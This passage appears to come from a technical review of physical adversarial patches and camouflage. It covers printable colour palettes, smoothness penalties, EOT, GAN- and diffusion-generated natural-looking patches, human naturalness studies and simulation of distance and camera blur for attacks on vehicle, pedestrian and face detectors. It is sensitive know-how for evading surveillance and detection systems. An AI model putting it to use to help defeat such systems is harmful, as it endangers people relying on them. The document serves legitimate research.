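| FCN-R50 | 1.2% | 18.7% | 21.3% | +2.5 | Yes |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 1.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | +1.0 | Yes |
| SegFormer-B2 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% | +0.5 | No |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | 0.3% | 3.7% | 3.5% | −0.3 | Yes |
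| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 32.6% | 55.3% | 43.4% | −12.0 | No |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 37.0% | 53.6% | 41.4% | −12.2 | No |
| RetinaNet | 3.4% | 5.4% | 5.1% | −0.2 | Yes |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.1% | 3.4% | 2.7% | −0.7 | Barely separate |
| FCOS | 4.9% | 6.6% | 5.6% | −1.0 | No |
| YOLOv8n | 3.7% | 6.2% | 4.4% | −1.8 | No |

Using printable colours strengthened the attack on some models and weakened it on others. The raw success rates understate the drop on CLIPSeg, because an unoptimised decal, the control, already defeats that model about a third of the time. After subtracting the control's success rate, the attack's success rate falls by about half for the prompt "a car", from 22.7% to 10.8%, and from 16.6% to 4.4% for "a parked car".

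The attack used gradients only from SegFormer-B0 and RetinaNet, so the largest differences, on DeepLabv3 and CLIPSeg, are differences in transfer. The choice of colours may affect how well a patch transfers to other models more than how well it works on the model used to design it.

With a single run for each ink set, the measured gamut came out ahead on all six fixed-class segmentation models, but when each run was repeated with three seeds, the two ink sets had non-overlapping ranges on only three of those models. Three seeds are still few, and if the ink set made no difference, the ranges would separate by chance one time in ten on each model. Chance would therefore explain about one separation among the 12 results, not the seven clear ones in the table. It could still explain a small one, such as the half-point gain on SegFormer-B2.

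The spread across seeds also reflects only the variation between optimisation runs. Every patch was tested on the same three vehicles, a box truck and two pickups, so thousands of views do not show whether the pattern holds for other vehicles. The gain on DeepLabv3 was measured only on the 27% of vehicles that the model located in the clean images.

### Tests of the palette

Shrestha and colleagues first suspected that the measured gamut helped because it was smaller and less saturated. Their optimisation already removed detail too fine for an airborne camera to capture, and a muted palette might have pushed the attack towards broader shapes that survive. To test this, they optimised 11 more patches against SegFormer-B0, changing only the ink set. One was a fresh run with the measured colours, reduced to eight inks.

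| What varied | Palette | Average chroma | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Measured gamut, 8 inks | 32.8 | 15.1% |
| Saturation, with 8 inks | Half the chroma | 16.4 | 10.3% |
| | 1.5 times the chroma | 47.7 | 14.6% |
| | Twice the chroma | 58.6 | 14.2% |
| Number of inks | 3 inks | 31.9 | 11.0% |
| | 5 inks | 31.7 | 11.9% |
| | 16 inks | 34.0 | 10.7% |
| | 32 inks | 33.7 | 12.6% |
| Hues, with 8 inks | Random hues A | 30.2 | 3.5% |
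| | Random hues B | 32.8 | 11.3% |
| | Random hues C | 27.5 | 13.6% |

Low saturation does not explain the advantage. The colour cube had an average chroma of 54.6, and the palettes on either side of that value worked about as well as the measured one. Only the most muted palette did clearly worse, which is the opposite of what would happen if low saturation helped.

The number of inks didn't correlate with the success rate either (correlation 0.02). This test isolates its variable less well than the saturation test, because palettes with different numbers of inks also contain different hues. It rules out a strong effect of palette size but could miss a modest one.

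The three random palettes had the same number of inks as the measured set and closely matched its lightness and chroma, but their hues were drawn at random. Their success rates ranged from 3.5% to 13.6%, and the standard deviation between palettes was three times that between seeds. The remaining differences in chroma cannot explain this variation, since the least saturated palette worked best. The specific colours available to the optimiser therefore seem to matter more than their number or saturation.

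Each palette had only one run, so differences of less than about four percentage points could be due to the seed. Three random palettes are also too few to show whether the printer's colours are unusually good for this attack or did well by chance. Shrestha and colleagues leave the mechanism unexplained. They tested the palettes only on SegFormer-B0, where the measured gamut had helped, so the results do not explain why the same colours weakened the attack on CLIPSeg.

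## Smoothness and spatial frequency

A pattern printed in accurate colours can still fail if its detail is too fine for the printer or the camera. Spatial frequency measures how rapidly a pattern changes across an image, so fine detail has a higher frequency than broad shapes. Most physical attacks favour smooth patterns, usually by adding a total variation penalty to the loss. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* credits Sharif and colleagues with introducing this penalty to physical attacks in 2016.

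### Total variation

For a pattern $p$ whose pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ has the value $p_{i,j}$, the total variation is

$$TV(p) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(p_{i+1,j} - p_{i,j})^2 + (p_{i,j+1} - p_{i,j})^2}$$

Each term combines a pixel's difference from the pixel below it with its difference from the pixel to its right. Some attacks add up squared differences instead, including the one designed to hide pedestrians in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The table compares the two penalties for 8-by-8-pixel greyscale patterns, where black is 0 and white is 1. If a pixel has no neighbour below it or to its right, that difference counts as 0.

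| Pattern | Total variation | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grey | 0 | 0 |
| Two-tone block, left half black and right half white | 8 | 8 |
| Even ramp from black on the left to white on the right | 8 | 1.1 |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 83.3 | 112 |
| The same checkerboard at a tenth of the contrast | 8.3 | 1.1 |

The checkerboard and the block each have 32 black and 32 white pixels, but the checkerboard's total variation is more than ten times as high. The gap widens in larger patterns because the checkerboard's total variation grows with its area, while the block's grows only with the length of its edge.

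Total variation is the same for a sharp edge as for a gradual change between the same two tones, so it permits bold shapes with crisp outlines. Squared differences favour the gradual change. Fading a pattern lowers both penalties even if its detail stays as fine, which is why the faint checkerboard scores about the same as the bold block. Uniform grey scores lowest but contains no adversarial pattern. To keep the patch from fading to grey, Yan and colleagues add a second penalty, $\max(0, \sigma_{min} - \sigma_p)$, which applies when the spread $\sigma_p$ of the patch's pixel values falls below a chosen minimum.

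The weight on a smoothness penalty is hard to interpret without the exact formula. Na and colleagues average the penalty over the pixels instead of summing it. For a patch of 300 by 300 pixels, a weight of 2.5 on the average has the same effect as a weight of about 0.00003 on the sum. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) give a summed smoothness penalty a weight of 0.000003 in *SwitchPatch*, where the patch's effect changes under coloured light or beside a chosen object.

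### How fine detail disappears

Attacks penalise total variation partly because the printer, lens and sensor all blur rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. Optimising only on digital files does not otherwise discourage such detail, and Jiang and colleagues describe total variation as a way to avoid overfitting to the digital domain.

Imperfect alignment also mixes neighbouring pixels. If the camera's grid is shifted half a pixel sideways from a printed checkerboard, every recorded pixel covers equal parts of black and white, and the whole pattern turns grey. The same shift changes only one column of the two-tone block.

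In *DOEPatch*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2023) compared the total variation of their T-shirt patches before and after printing. Printing lowered it slightly, by at most 0.00077 on their scale, which they attribute to colours the printer could not reproduce. Fading and blurring both lower total variation, so this measurement cannot show how much fine detail the printer lost. They set the weight of the total variation penalty partly by eye, raising it when a patch looked noisy.

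Misalignment is hard to avoid on clothing, because the same garment sits differently on different bodies. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, prepared for this when designing a shirt and trousers. They optimised a texture about 10% larger than needed in each direction, and at each step cropped it at a random position before wrapping it around a 3D figure. They then printed the central crop. In simulation, shifting the texture weakened every attack, but it weakened those optimised without random cropping the most. The design also included a total-variation penalty, which the researchers did not test separately.

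### Penalties, cut-offs and the camera's limit

A smoothness penalty discourages fine detail but doesn't rule it out, just as the colour penalty discourages unprintable colours without ruling them out. To exclude fine detail entirely, the attacker can write the pattern as a sum of waves and let the optimiser adjust only the slowly varying, low-frequency ones. In a grey pattern of 256 by 256 pixels, keeping the lowest 32 frequencies in each direction leaves 1,024 adjustable values out of 65,536. This hard restriction would blur the two-tone block, even though the block's total variation is low, because its sharp edge contains high frequencies.

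Research on image files first showed that low frequencies help attacks. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018), Guo, Frank and Weinberger restricted existing query-based attacks to low frequencies and needed two to four times fewer queries to the target model. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019), Sharma, Ding and Brubaker tested whether this advantage came from the low frequencies themselves or only from having fewer values to search. They kept different frequency bands and found that attacks improved only when the low frequencies remained. Against these low-frequency attacks, defences based on adversarial training, which teaches a model with perturbed images, were about as vulnerable as undefended models. People could see the perturbations at a budget of 16 grey levels. Both studies concern search and transfer, so they do not show how well low-frequency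 patterns survive printing.

A band limit set by the camera takes its cut-off from the size of the pattern and the distance to it. Shrestha and colleagues calculate how many texels, the pixels of the pattern's file, fall within one image pixel:

$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s}$$

$R$ is the number of texels along one side of the decal, $s$ is the length of that side, and $g$ is the width of ground that one image pixel covers. Their decal had 256 texels across 2.0 m, and each image pixel covered 0.056 m, so

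$$\rho = \frac{256 \times 0.056}{2.0} = 7.17$$

The decal therefore spans only about 36 image pixels. A camera needs at least two pixels to record a light stripe and a dark one, so the narrowest pair it can record is about 14 texels, or 11 cm, wide. Before pasting the decal into an image, the optimiser applies a Gaussian blur whose width depends on $\rho$.

In principle, such a limit weakens the attack only slightly, because the camera would have averaged away most of the detail that the limit removes. It also stops the optimiser from exploiting a simulation that samples single texels where a real sensor would average them. But the limit suits only one distance. Across the whole image collection, $g$ ranged from 0.028 to 0.254 m, which would put $\rho$ between 3.6 and 32.5.

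### Sparing a design's own edges

Shrestha and colleagues started from a reference design that they wanted the finished decal to resemble. Ordinary total variation would have penalised the design's outlines along with the noise, so they used an anchored version:

$$L_{flat} = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\lVert \nabla \delta(u) \rVert \exp(-\lVert \nabla a(u) \rVert / \kappa)\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the decal, $a$ is the reference design, $u$ is a position on it, $\nabla$ measures how steeply the colours change there, and $\kappa$ is a constant set to 0.10. The exponential equals 1 where the design is flat, so the full penalty applies, but it falls to 0.007 where the design changes by 0.5, so an edge in the decal there adds almost nothing to the penalty. This pushes the areas between outlines towards constant colours and preserves the outlines. It also shifts the attack's contrast towards edges that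 a designer chose, which may not be where the model is most sensitive.

Adding the band limit, anchored total variation, a restricted palette and the reference design to a 1.2 m decal reduced its success rate on SegFormer-B0 from 4.2% to 0.1%. All four constraints changed together, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of smoothness. In shorter runs of 400 steps, the success rate was highest with only the band limit and anchored total variation. Shrestha and colleagues discount this result because 400 steps were too few to train an unconstrained pattern with 196,608 adjustable values. It does fit Guo and colleagues' finding that restricting an attack to low frequencies makes the search easier.

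### Random shifts as a low-pass filter

EOT can favour smooth patterns even without a penalty. Suppose a model is linear, at least for small changes to the image, and multiplies the pixel at position $u$ by a weight $w(u)$:

$$f(x) = \sum_u w(u)\,x(u)$$

Shifting the image by $s$ moves the pixel at $u$ to $u+s$, where it meets the weight $w(u+s)$. The gradient for that pixel is therefore $w(u+s)$. If each shift has probability $q(s)$, the average gradient is

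$$\bar g(u) = \sum_s q(s)\,w(u+s)$$

Averaging over random shifts convolves the original gradient with the distribution of shifts. (Strictly, the distribution is reversed, which makes no difference if shifts in opposite directions are equally likely.) Each value becomes a weighted average of its neighbours, as in a blurred photograph.

The effect on each frequency follows by treating the gradient as a sum of waves. For a symmetric distribution, averaging multiplies a wave with $k$ cycles per pixel by

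$$Q(k) = \sum_s q(s)\cos(2\pi k s)$$

A uniform gradient has $k = 0$ and keeps its full strength, and no wave can become stronger. If the shifts are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 pixels along a row, all equally likely, the results are:

| Width of one light-and-dark cycle | Strength that remains |
|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 20% |
| 5 pixels | 0% |
| 10 pixels | 65% |
| 20 pixels | 90% |
| No variation | 100% |

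Averaging over shifts thus acts as a low-pass filter, which weakens fine detail more than broad shapes. This is why EOT replaced the alternating pattern with a uniform one in the four-pixel example. However, a finer pattern is not always weakened more. Stripes repeating every 2 pixels survive better here than stripes repeating every 5, and they would keep their full strength if every shift were an even number of pixels.

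The 2019 translation-invariant attack by Dong and colleagues relies on this result, with its fixed blurring kernel $W$ in place of the distribution of shifts:

$$x' \leftarrow \mathrm{Clip}\big\{x' + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(W * \nabla_{x'} J(x', y)\big)\big\}$$

Taking the sign brings back hard edges, because every value becomes either $+\alpha$ or $-\alpha$. The resulting step has broad, uniform patches instead of a smooth gradient.

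Dong and colleagues justify the blur for neural networks by assuming that the gradient at each pixel stays nearly the same when the image shifts by up to ten pixels, because small shifts barely change a convolutional network's output. But if shifts did not change the output at all, the gradient would move with the image. EOT would then shift each gradient back before averaging, so the average would keep all the fine detail and there would be no blur. The blur is therefore a good approximation only when the model's response to fine detail depends on that detail's exact position.

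### Tests of the penalty

Total variation mostly brought modest benefits in the 2026 tests. Yuan and Zhang tried weights of 0, 0.5, 2.5 and 5.0 for targeted attacks in their reconstructed scenes. Higher weights slightly raised success at the distances where the patches already worked best, and success fell a little more slowly as the camera moved away. The patches worked over much the same range of angles and distances, since a smooth patch still shrinks with distance and looks narrower from the side. Their default attack also used EOT with random shifts, which may have left little fine detail for the penalty to remove.

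*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* reports a clearer optimum. In digital tests, the attack was weaker without the smoothness penalty, strongest at weights of about 1.0 and 2.5, and weaker again under heavy smoothing. The researchers used 2.5 for their main experiments, partly because the patch looked less unnatural. They kept the weight on printable colours fixed, so the best smoothness weight might differ if that weight changed.

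A much wider range of weights had less effect on the robot attack by Huang and colleagues. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 100 reduced the patch's share of high-frequency content by 98.7%, and they report that the patches still worked. They wanted to make the patch less conspicuous, so this result shows that the attack did not need most of its fine detail, but not that smoothing made it more robust. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) goes further and concludes from camouflage tests that smooth, continuous textures resist environmental interference better.

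Yan and colleagues removed each of their three attack losses in turn, but not the smoothness term, so their results do not show how much that term contributed.

A total-variation penalty does not guarantee a smooth texture. Zhang and colleagues used this penalty when optimising clothes against an undefended detector. The clothes hid the wearer in 96.09% of physical test images, but in only 28.12% when the detector used local gradient smoothing, a defence that suppresses regions of an image where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. The texture had evidently kept enough sharp changes for the defence to act on. Clothes optimised against three models together, none of which used this defence, hid the wearer in 82.81% of images when it was active.

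### Patterns that need fine detail

Smoothing a pattern removes detail that a nearby camera could record. At the distance used to design the aerial decal, the camera records about 36 by 36 separate values, or roughly 1,300 per colour channel. A camera close enough to give each texel its own pixel would record 65,536, about 51 times as many. An optimiser that can use all of them has far more ways to influence the model, but a decal blurred for the distant camera still lacks that detail when the camera moves closer. A smooth pattern can also be too weak in every view, as the uniform pattern in the four-pixel example was when the budget was small.

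*From Pixels to Reality* (2026) applies this reasoning to patches shown to a face-recognition camera on a phone screen. It describes versions of the attack with and without a total variation penalty, and argues that smoothness matters less on a screen and that dropping the penalty makes the patch more expressive. A screen avoids the spread of ink, but the camera still blurs and samples the picture, so the argument is strongest when the phone fills much of the frame.

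Physical tests by Yan and colleagues also suggest that a smooth patch does not always work better at closer range. They printed a 24 cm patch and ran 20 trials at each combination of three distances and three angles. The attack was stronger at 1 to 1.5 m than at 0.5 m. The patch's lack of fine detail could have weakened the attack at close range, but so could having less of the person in the frame. Separating the two explanations would require testing a less smooth patch of the same size at the same distances.

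## Natural-looking and inconspicuous patterns

Smoothing removes the speckle from a patch, but the patch can still look unlike an ordinary shirt design. Many attacks therefore constrain how the pattern looks to people. Wei and colleagues call this goal stealthiness and define it as "not easily noticed by the observer or imperceptible to human eyes". This definition combines two different properties, and other papers add a third.

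An imperceptible perturbation leaves the object looking the same as before. An inconspicuous pattern is visible but attracts no attention in its setting. A natural-looking pattern resembles a plausible object or design. A pattern can have any one of these properties without the other two:

| Example | Imperceptible change | Inconspicuous | Natural-looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poster of bright coloured noise, altered too slightly to see | Yes | No | No |
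| A small patch of meaningless grey marks on a scuffed wall | No | Yes | No |
| A large picture of a dog on a plain T-shirt | No | No | Yes |

None of them makes a pattern printable either. The grey marks may be finer than the printer's dots, and a realistic peacock may need blues outside its gamut. Duan, Ma and colleagues, who wrote *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), tested how faint a printed perturbation could be by running an ordinary iterative attack at budgets of 16, 32, 64 and 128 grey levels. To make a printed tree texture pass for a street sign, the attack needed 128 levels, which is plainly visible, and on a jersey it failed even at 128. (Attacks that include a real printer in the optimisation have worked within a budget of 4.)

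### Penalising visible change

The EOT objective already contains a penalty on visible change, measured as a distance in CIELAB. That distance treats a smooth area and a textured one alike, although people notice changes much less in busy texture. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, therefore divide each pixel's change by the local variation $\sigma(u)$ around it:

$$D(x, x') = \frac{1}{hw} \sum_{u} \frac{|x(u) - x'(u)|}{\sigma(u) + c}$$

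The sum runs over a patch of $h$ by $w$ pixels, and the small constant $c$ prevents division by zero. Before optimising, the attack looks for a position where the model relies heavily on the image and the texture can hide large changes. It then scales a pixel's red, green and blue values by the same factor, which makes the pixel lighter or darker but keeps its hue.

The patches covered 14% of each image. Dutta and Zhang showed pairs of clean and altered images to 28 people with a background in machine learning. The participants picked out the altered image in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% when the patch came from an attack limited to 16 grey levels per value. Printed patches succeeded 70% of the time on average, even though they were made without adaptation to printing.

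### Borrowing a natural texture

Duan and colleagues let the perturbation be large and make it look like something else, such as rust, snow or wood grain. They use style transfer, a technique that redraws one image in the texture and colours of another. Their attack minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = (\mathcal{L}_s + \mathcal{L}_c + \mathcal{L}_m) + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{adv}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_c$ preserves the content of the original image, $\mathcal{L}_m$ is a total-variation penalty and $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ is the attack's own loss. The style loss $\mathcal{L}_s$ compares the pattern with a reference image $x^s$:

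$$\mathcal{L}_s = \sum_{l} \big\lVert \mathcal{G}(F_l(x^s)) - \mathcal{G}(F_l(x')) \big\rVert_2^2$$

$F_l$ gives the features that a network detects at layer $l$, such as edges and blobs of colour. The Gram matrix $\mathcal{G}$ measures how strongly each pair of features occurs together, summed over the whole image. Because the sum discards position, the optimiser can rearrange the stains or the grain with little effect on the style, and the attack uses this.

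The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between a natural appearance and a strong attack. Duan and colleagues raised it from 1,000 to 10,000 until the attack worked. In a test on 2,000 images, a larger $\lambda$ raised the success rate by up to 20%, and a larger region raised it by up to 40%.

### Searching among generated images

Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, take every candidate patch from an image generator. They use a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$, called the latent vector, into a realistic picture. The attack leaves the generator fixed and adjusts only $z$. Simplified, each step is

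$$z \leftarrow \mathrm{Clip}_{[-\tau, \tau]}\big\{ z - \eta \nabla_z \big( L_{det}(G(z)) + 0.1 \, L_{tv}(G(z)) \big) \big\}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $L_{det}$ is the detector's confidence that it sees a person, and $L_{tv}$ is total variation.

A colour patch of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values, but the latent vector that generates it has only 120. From any given picture, the optimiser can therefore move in at most 120 independent directions, each of which changes the whole picture. Almost all arrangements of pixels, including the garish noise that unconstrained optimisation tends to produce, lie outside the generator's range.

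The latent values are clipped because the generator learned from draws from a standard normal distribution, and values far from zero can give unrealistic pictures. Raising the limit $\tau$ makes the attack stronger but can make the patch less realistic. The default was 50, a very loose limit, since a standard normal draw almost never exceeds 5.

The small search space also limits robustness. Without any transformations, one patch cut a detector's mean average precision to 8.67%. Under a combination of rotation, shifts, creases, blur and other changes, it rose to 63.37%, and optimising the patch over the same changes lowered it only to 60.44%. Hu and colleagues suspect that the latent space may contain no patch that withstands all of them. For rotation alone, EOT did help, lowering mean average precision from 13.42% to 10.16%.

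*The Outline of Deception* describes attacks with an even smaller search space, which use ordinary stickers and optimise only their position and angle.

### Diffusion models and camouflage

Newer attacks replace the GAN with a diffusion model, which builds a picture by removing noise in many steps. *AdvLogo* (2024) moved in this direction after judging that patches from a GAN's latent space give up too much attack strength. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, lists several ways to steer the generation:

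- One attack adjusts the model's compressed version of the image to lower the detector's confidence, and averages over transformations with EOT.
- Another alters the frequencies of that compressed image at the last denoising step, together with the embedding that stands for an empty text prompt.
- A third first finds the noise and settings that reproduce a picture of the attacker's choice, then changes the result only inside a mask, so the finished patch keeps the chosen style.

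Adversarial clothing can also use camouflage, which people already accept as a design. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) builds camouflage from Voronoi cells, regions that each surround one point, and optimises the positions of the points. *AdvTiles* (2026) composes the texture from an arrangement of learnable tiles. Neither method needs a generator to keep the pattern plausible, because the cells and tiles already do that.

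### How researchers measure naturalness

The simplest way to test whether an altered image looks natural is to ask people. Duan and colleagues showed 130 participants one altered image at a time and asked whether it was "natural and realistic". The participants said yes for 80.7% of the style-transfer images, 77.3% of those with changes limited to 16 grey levels, and 19.0% of those with an unrestricted patch. The team had removed failed attacks beforehand. They included no unaltered photographs, so we don't know how often participants would have said yes to those.

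The wording and format of the question strongly affect the results. Perturbations with a budget of 16 grey levels looked natural to most of these participants, but Dutta and Zhang's participants almost always spotted a patch with the same budget when they saw the clean image beside it. The studies used different images and altered different areas, but they also tested different properties, since a side-by-side comparison measures imperceptibility and a single image measures naturalness.

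Hu and colleagues asked two groups of 24 people to vote for patches that looked natural. In the published examples, their own patches received 62.5% to 75.0% of the possible votes, the surveillance patch by Thys and colleagues received 8.3%, and a real photograph of a dog received 100%. Diffusion models may have narrowed the gap between generated patches and real pictures. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) surveyed 114 people, some of whom ranked the generated patches above real images. But ratings of a patch shown by itself are weak evidence of how natural it looks on a person or a car.

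Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, tested how natural adversarial patterns look in a scene. Of the 48 physical attacks they surveyed, 20 were described as natural or stealthy, but 11 of those 20 had no experiment to support the description. The team used a driving simulator to render 2,688 images of vehicles with patterns from five attacks, with ordinary car paintwork, or clean, and varied the background, light, angle and distance. Each of 126 participants viewed 320 images for 2.5 seconds apiece while a device tracked their gaze, and rated each image from 1 to 5.

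Clean cars averaged 3.93 and the most natural attack 2.77. Since even clean cars fell well short of 5, the simulator's own look probably lowered every rating. Changing the viewing conditions improved an attack's rating by up to 34.73% and could also reverse a ranking. One attack looked more natural than the style-transfer attack overall, but less natural from some angles and at a distance of 10 metres.

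Automatic scores are easier to obtain than survey ratings. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lists several that papers use to measure imperceptibility, including SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and LPIPS, which compares features extracted by a trained network. Li and colleagues calculated how well such scores matched the order of the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They also trained their own network on the ratings and gaze data, and later tested both the scores and the network on 504 real photographs.

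| Score | Correlation, simulated images | Correlation, real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| LPIPS | 0.11 | −0.27 |
| Network trained on the ratings | 0.75 | 0.43 |

SSIM and LPIPS do badly here partly because they measure distance from an original, and a design can differ greatly from the original and still look ordinary. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), which disguises attacks on traffic signs as natural damage, reports that heavier damage makes the attack stronger and lowers SSIM, but a badly worn sign may look just as real as a lightly worn one. Similarity scores also don't measure whether a picture suits its setting. Li and colleagues raised one attack's rating by 8.09% just by basing its pattern on a cat instead of a bird. The scores don't measure attention either, although participants rated attacks as less natural when their gaze stayed more on the vehicle.

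### The price in attack strength

Hu and colleagues compared a natural-looking patch optimised against YOLOv2, the less constrained patch of Thys and colleagues, and a plain grey square on the same test images. The figures are mean average precision, so lower means a stronger attack. The last column is the natural patch's improvement over the grey square divided by the Thys patch's improvement over it.

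| Detector | Grey | Natural-looking | Free | Share of effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 72.66% | 12.06% | 2.13% | 86% |
| YOLOv4tiny | 64.74% | 24.89% | 3.25% | 65% |
| YOLOv3tiny | 67.52% | 32.12% | 8.74% | 60% |
| YOLOv3 | 74.17% | 43.50% | 22.51% | 59% |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.54% | 52.54% | 39.41% | 41% |
| YOLOv4 | 66.52% | 50.56% | 12.89% | 30% |

The natural-looking patch was slightly less effective than the unconstrained patch on the detector it was designed for, and the gap was much larger on other detectors. The exact shares mean little because the comparison used only one patch of each kind, made by different teams with different settings, but the unconstrained patch was more effective on all six detectors. Hu and colleagues argue that this is because detectors learn during training to ignore the variation found in ordinary pictures, so a patch disturbs them less as it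 comes to resemble an ordinary picture.

These tests were digital. The team also filmed a person wearing a printed shirt. The detector found the person in 23.80% of cases in a laboratory and 43.14% on grass, but nobody wore the free patch for comparison.

Some comparisons seem to show that making a patch look natural doesn't reduce its success, or even increases it. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) cites flower-like patches that succeeded up to three times as often as a free patch. In Duan and colleagues' digital test, style transfer worked on 122 of 150 images and the free patch on 101, but style transfer could alter the whole object and the patch only a circle within it. A free attack can use any pattern, including a natural-looking one, so a perfect free attack of the same size could never do worse on the images and model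 used for the optimisation. A natural-looking patch can do better only if the free one was smaller or poorly optimised, or if it overfitted and then did badly on new images or models.

An inconspicuous patch can also appear as effective as an unconstrained one because both succeed almost every time, which leaves little room for a difference to show. Dutta and Zhang's barely visible patches fooled four ImageNet models 99.1% to 99.6% of the time, and the unconstrained patch of Brown and colleagues fooled them 97.9% to 100% of the time.

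Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, tested realistic patches on vision transformers, newer models that divide an image into squares and relate every square to all the others. They trained four of these models to tell people from other objects, then optimised patches with EOT, simulated creases in cloth and a penalty for differing from a chosen picture.

| Model | People missed with the patch |
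|---|---|
| DINO | 99.97% |
| ViT, trained on ImageNet-1k | 66.40% |
| DINOv3 | 65.17% |
| ViT, trained on ImageNet-21k | 40.04% |

The study describes this as transfer from older convolutional networks, but it appears to have optimised a separate patch for each transformer, in which case only the method transferred. It also doesn't measure how much realism weakens the attack, because it doesn't include a patch optimised without the realism constraint or a random-noise patch for comparison. The test patches covered 30% to 60% of the image, enough to hide much of a person whatever the pattern. All the tests were digital.

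### Comparing at equal risk of being noticed

Defenders of natural-looking patterns can reply that a comparison at equal size is unfair, because people may remove a garish patch before it does anything. Suppose a pattern fools the model with probability $a$ and someone notices and removes it with probability $q$. If the two are independent, it succeeds overall with probability

$$a(1 - q)$$

Suppose a free patch has $a = 0.95$ and a natural-looking one has $a = 0.80$. If people remove the natural-looking patch 10% of the time, it succeeds in 72% of attempts. The free patch does worse than that if people remove it more than about 24% of the time.

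Another way to equalise the risk is to shrink the free patch until people notice it no more often than the natural one. That could lower the success rate far more than making the patch look natural does. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025), patches of 32 by 32 pixels had a success rate of 97.75% on one classifier, while patches of 8 by 8 pixels had a success rate of only 19.32%.

Many automatic defences also look for regions that stand out, so the benefit of an inconspicuous patch can be measured against them. Dutta and Zhang tested their patches and the free patch of Brown and colleagues against six such defences. Their own patches succeeded 78.6% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% to 46.8% for the free patch. Without a defence, the two were almost equally successful on the same classifier, at 99.5% and 99.1%.

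None of these studies measured $q$ for human observers. Participants asked to judge naturalness look more closely than a passer-by does, and a person may notice a dog on a T-shirt without suspecting anything. When no one is watching the scene, $q$ is close to zero and the free patch keeps its advantage. The reversals that Li and colleagues found add a practical difficulty, because people may notice two patterns equally often from one position but not from another.

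## Distance, blur and sensor sampling

Attacks on pedestrian detectors usually simulate distance by shrinking the pattern to fit a smaller figure. In a real photograph, air also shifts the pattern's colours, the lens and sensor blur it, and the camera's software then sharpens the result. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, blame this mismatch for the weakness of earlier patches at medium and long range. Their method, the Full Distance Attack, simulates all of these effects. They also tested whether stronger randomisation could work as well.

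### From the pattern to the pixels

Air scatters some of the pattern's light away from the camera and scatters skylight towards it. If a colour channel has the value $I_0$ close up and the sky has the value $P_{sky}$, the value at distance $d$ is

$$I_d = I_0 \, e^{-\beta d} + P_{sky}\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

The scattering rate $\beta$ depends on the light's wavelength and on how hazy the air is. The sky adds the same amount of light to every part of the pattern, so the difference between any two colours is multiplied by $e^{-\beta d}$ at distance $d$. Over 40 m, that factor is about 0.98 when visibility is 10 km and 0.46 in fog with a visibility of 200 m. In clear weather, the camera therefore changes the pattern much more than the air does.

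Many cameras have an anti-aliasing filter, which deliberately blurs the light before it reaches the sensor. It prevents aliasing, in which detail too fine for the sensor turns into a false, coarser pattern. Suppose stripes fall on a row of sensor cells, and their brightness at position $x$, measured in cells, is

$$b(x) = 0.5 + 0.5\cos(2\pi \cdot 0.9\,x)$$

If each cell recorded only the brightness at its centre, the first six readings would be 1.00, 0.90, 0.65, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.00. Stripes nine times as wide, at 0.1 cycles per cell instead of 0.9, give the same readings, so the picture would show broad stripes that do not exist.

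Real sensor cells average the light across their width. If there are no gaps between the cells, the averaging leaves 11% of the contrast of the fine stripes and 98% of the contrast of the broad ones. The anti-aliasing filter weakens the fine stripes further. But a program that shrinks a digital pattern by, for example, keeping every tenth pixel produces the false stripes at full contrast, and an optimiser can then produce an attack that depends on them.

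### A converter with 15 parameters

Cheng and colleagues built a distant image converter that applies the scattering formula, then two blurs, then a set of camera filters. The blurring stage is

$$I'_d = \big(k^{\square}_{x_d\gamma_C} * k^{\circ}_{x_d\gamma_A} * I_d\big)\big\downarrow_{x_d}$$

The kernel $k^{\circ}$ averages over a circle, like the anti-aliasing filter, and $k^{\square}$ averages over a square, like a sensor cell. The arrow means that the converter keeps one value for every $x_d$ pixels, where $x_d$ is the pattern's height in the file divided by its height in the photograph. The widths $\gamma_A$ and $\gamma_C$ are properties of the camera, so they stay the same at every distance. If a pattern 200 pixels tall spans 20 pixels of the photograph, $x_d$ is 10, and a filter that blurs over 1.5 pixels of the photograph must blur over 15 pixels of the file. The blur must come before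 the shrinking, because shrinking an unblurred image would create false patterns.

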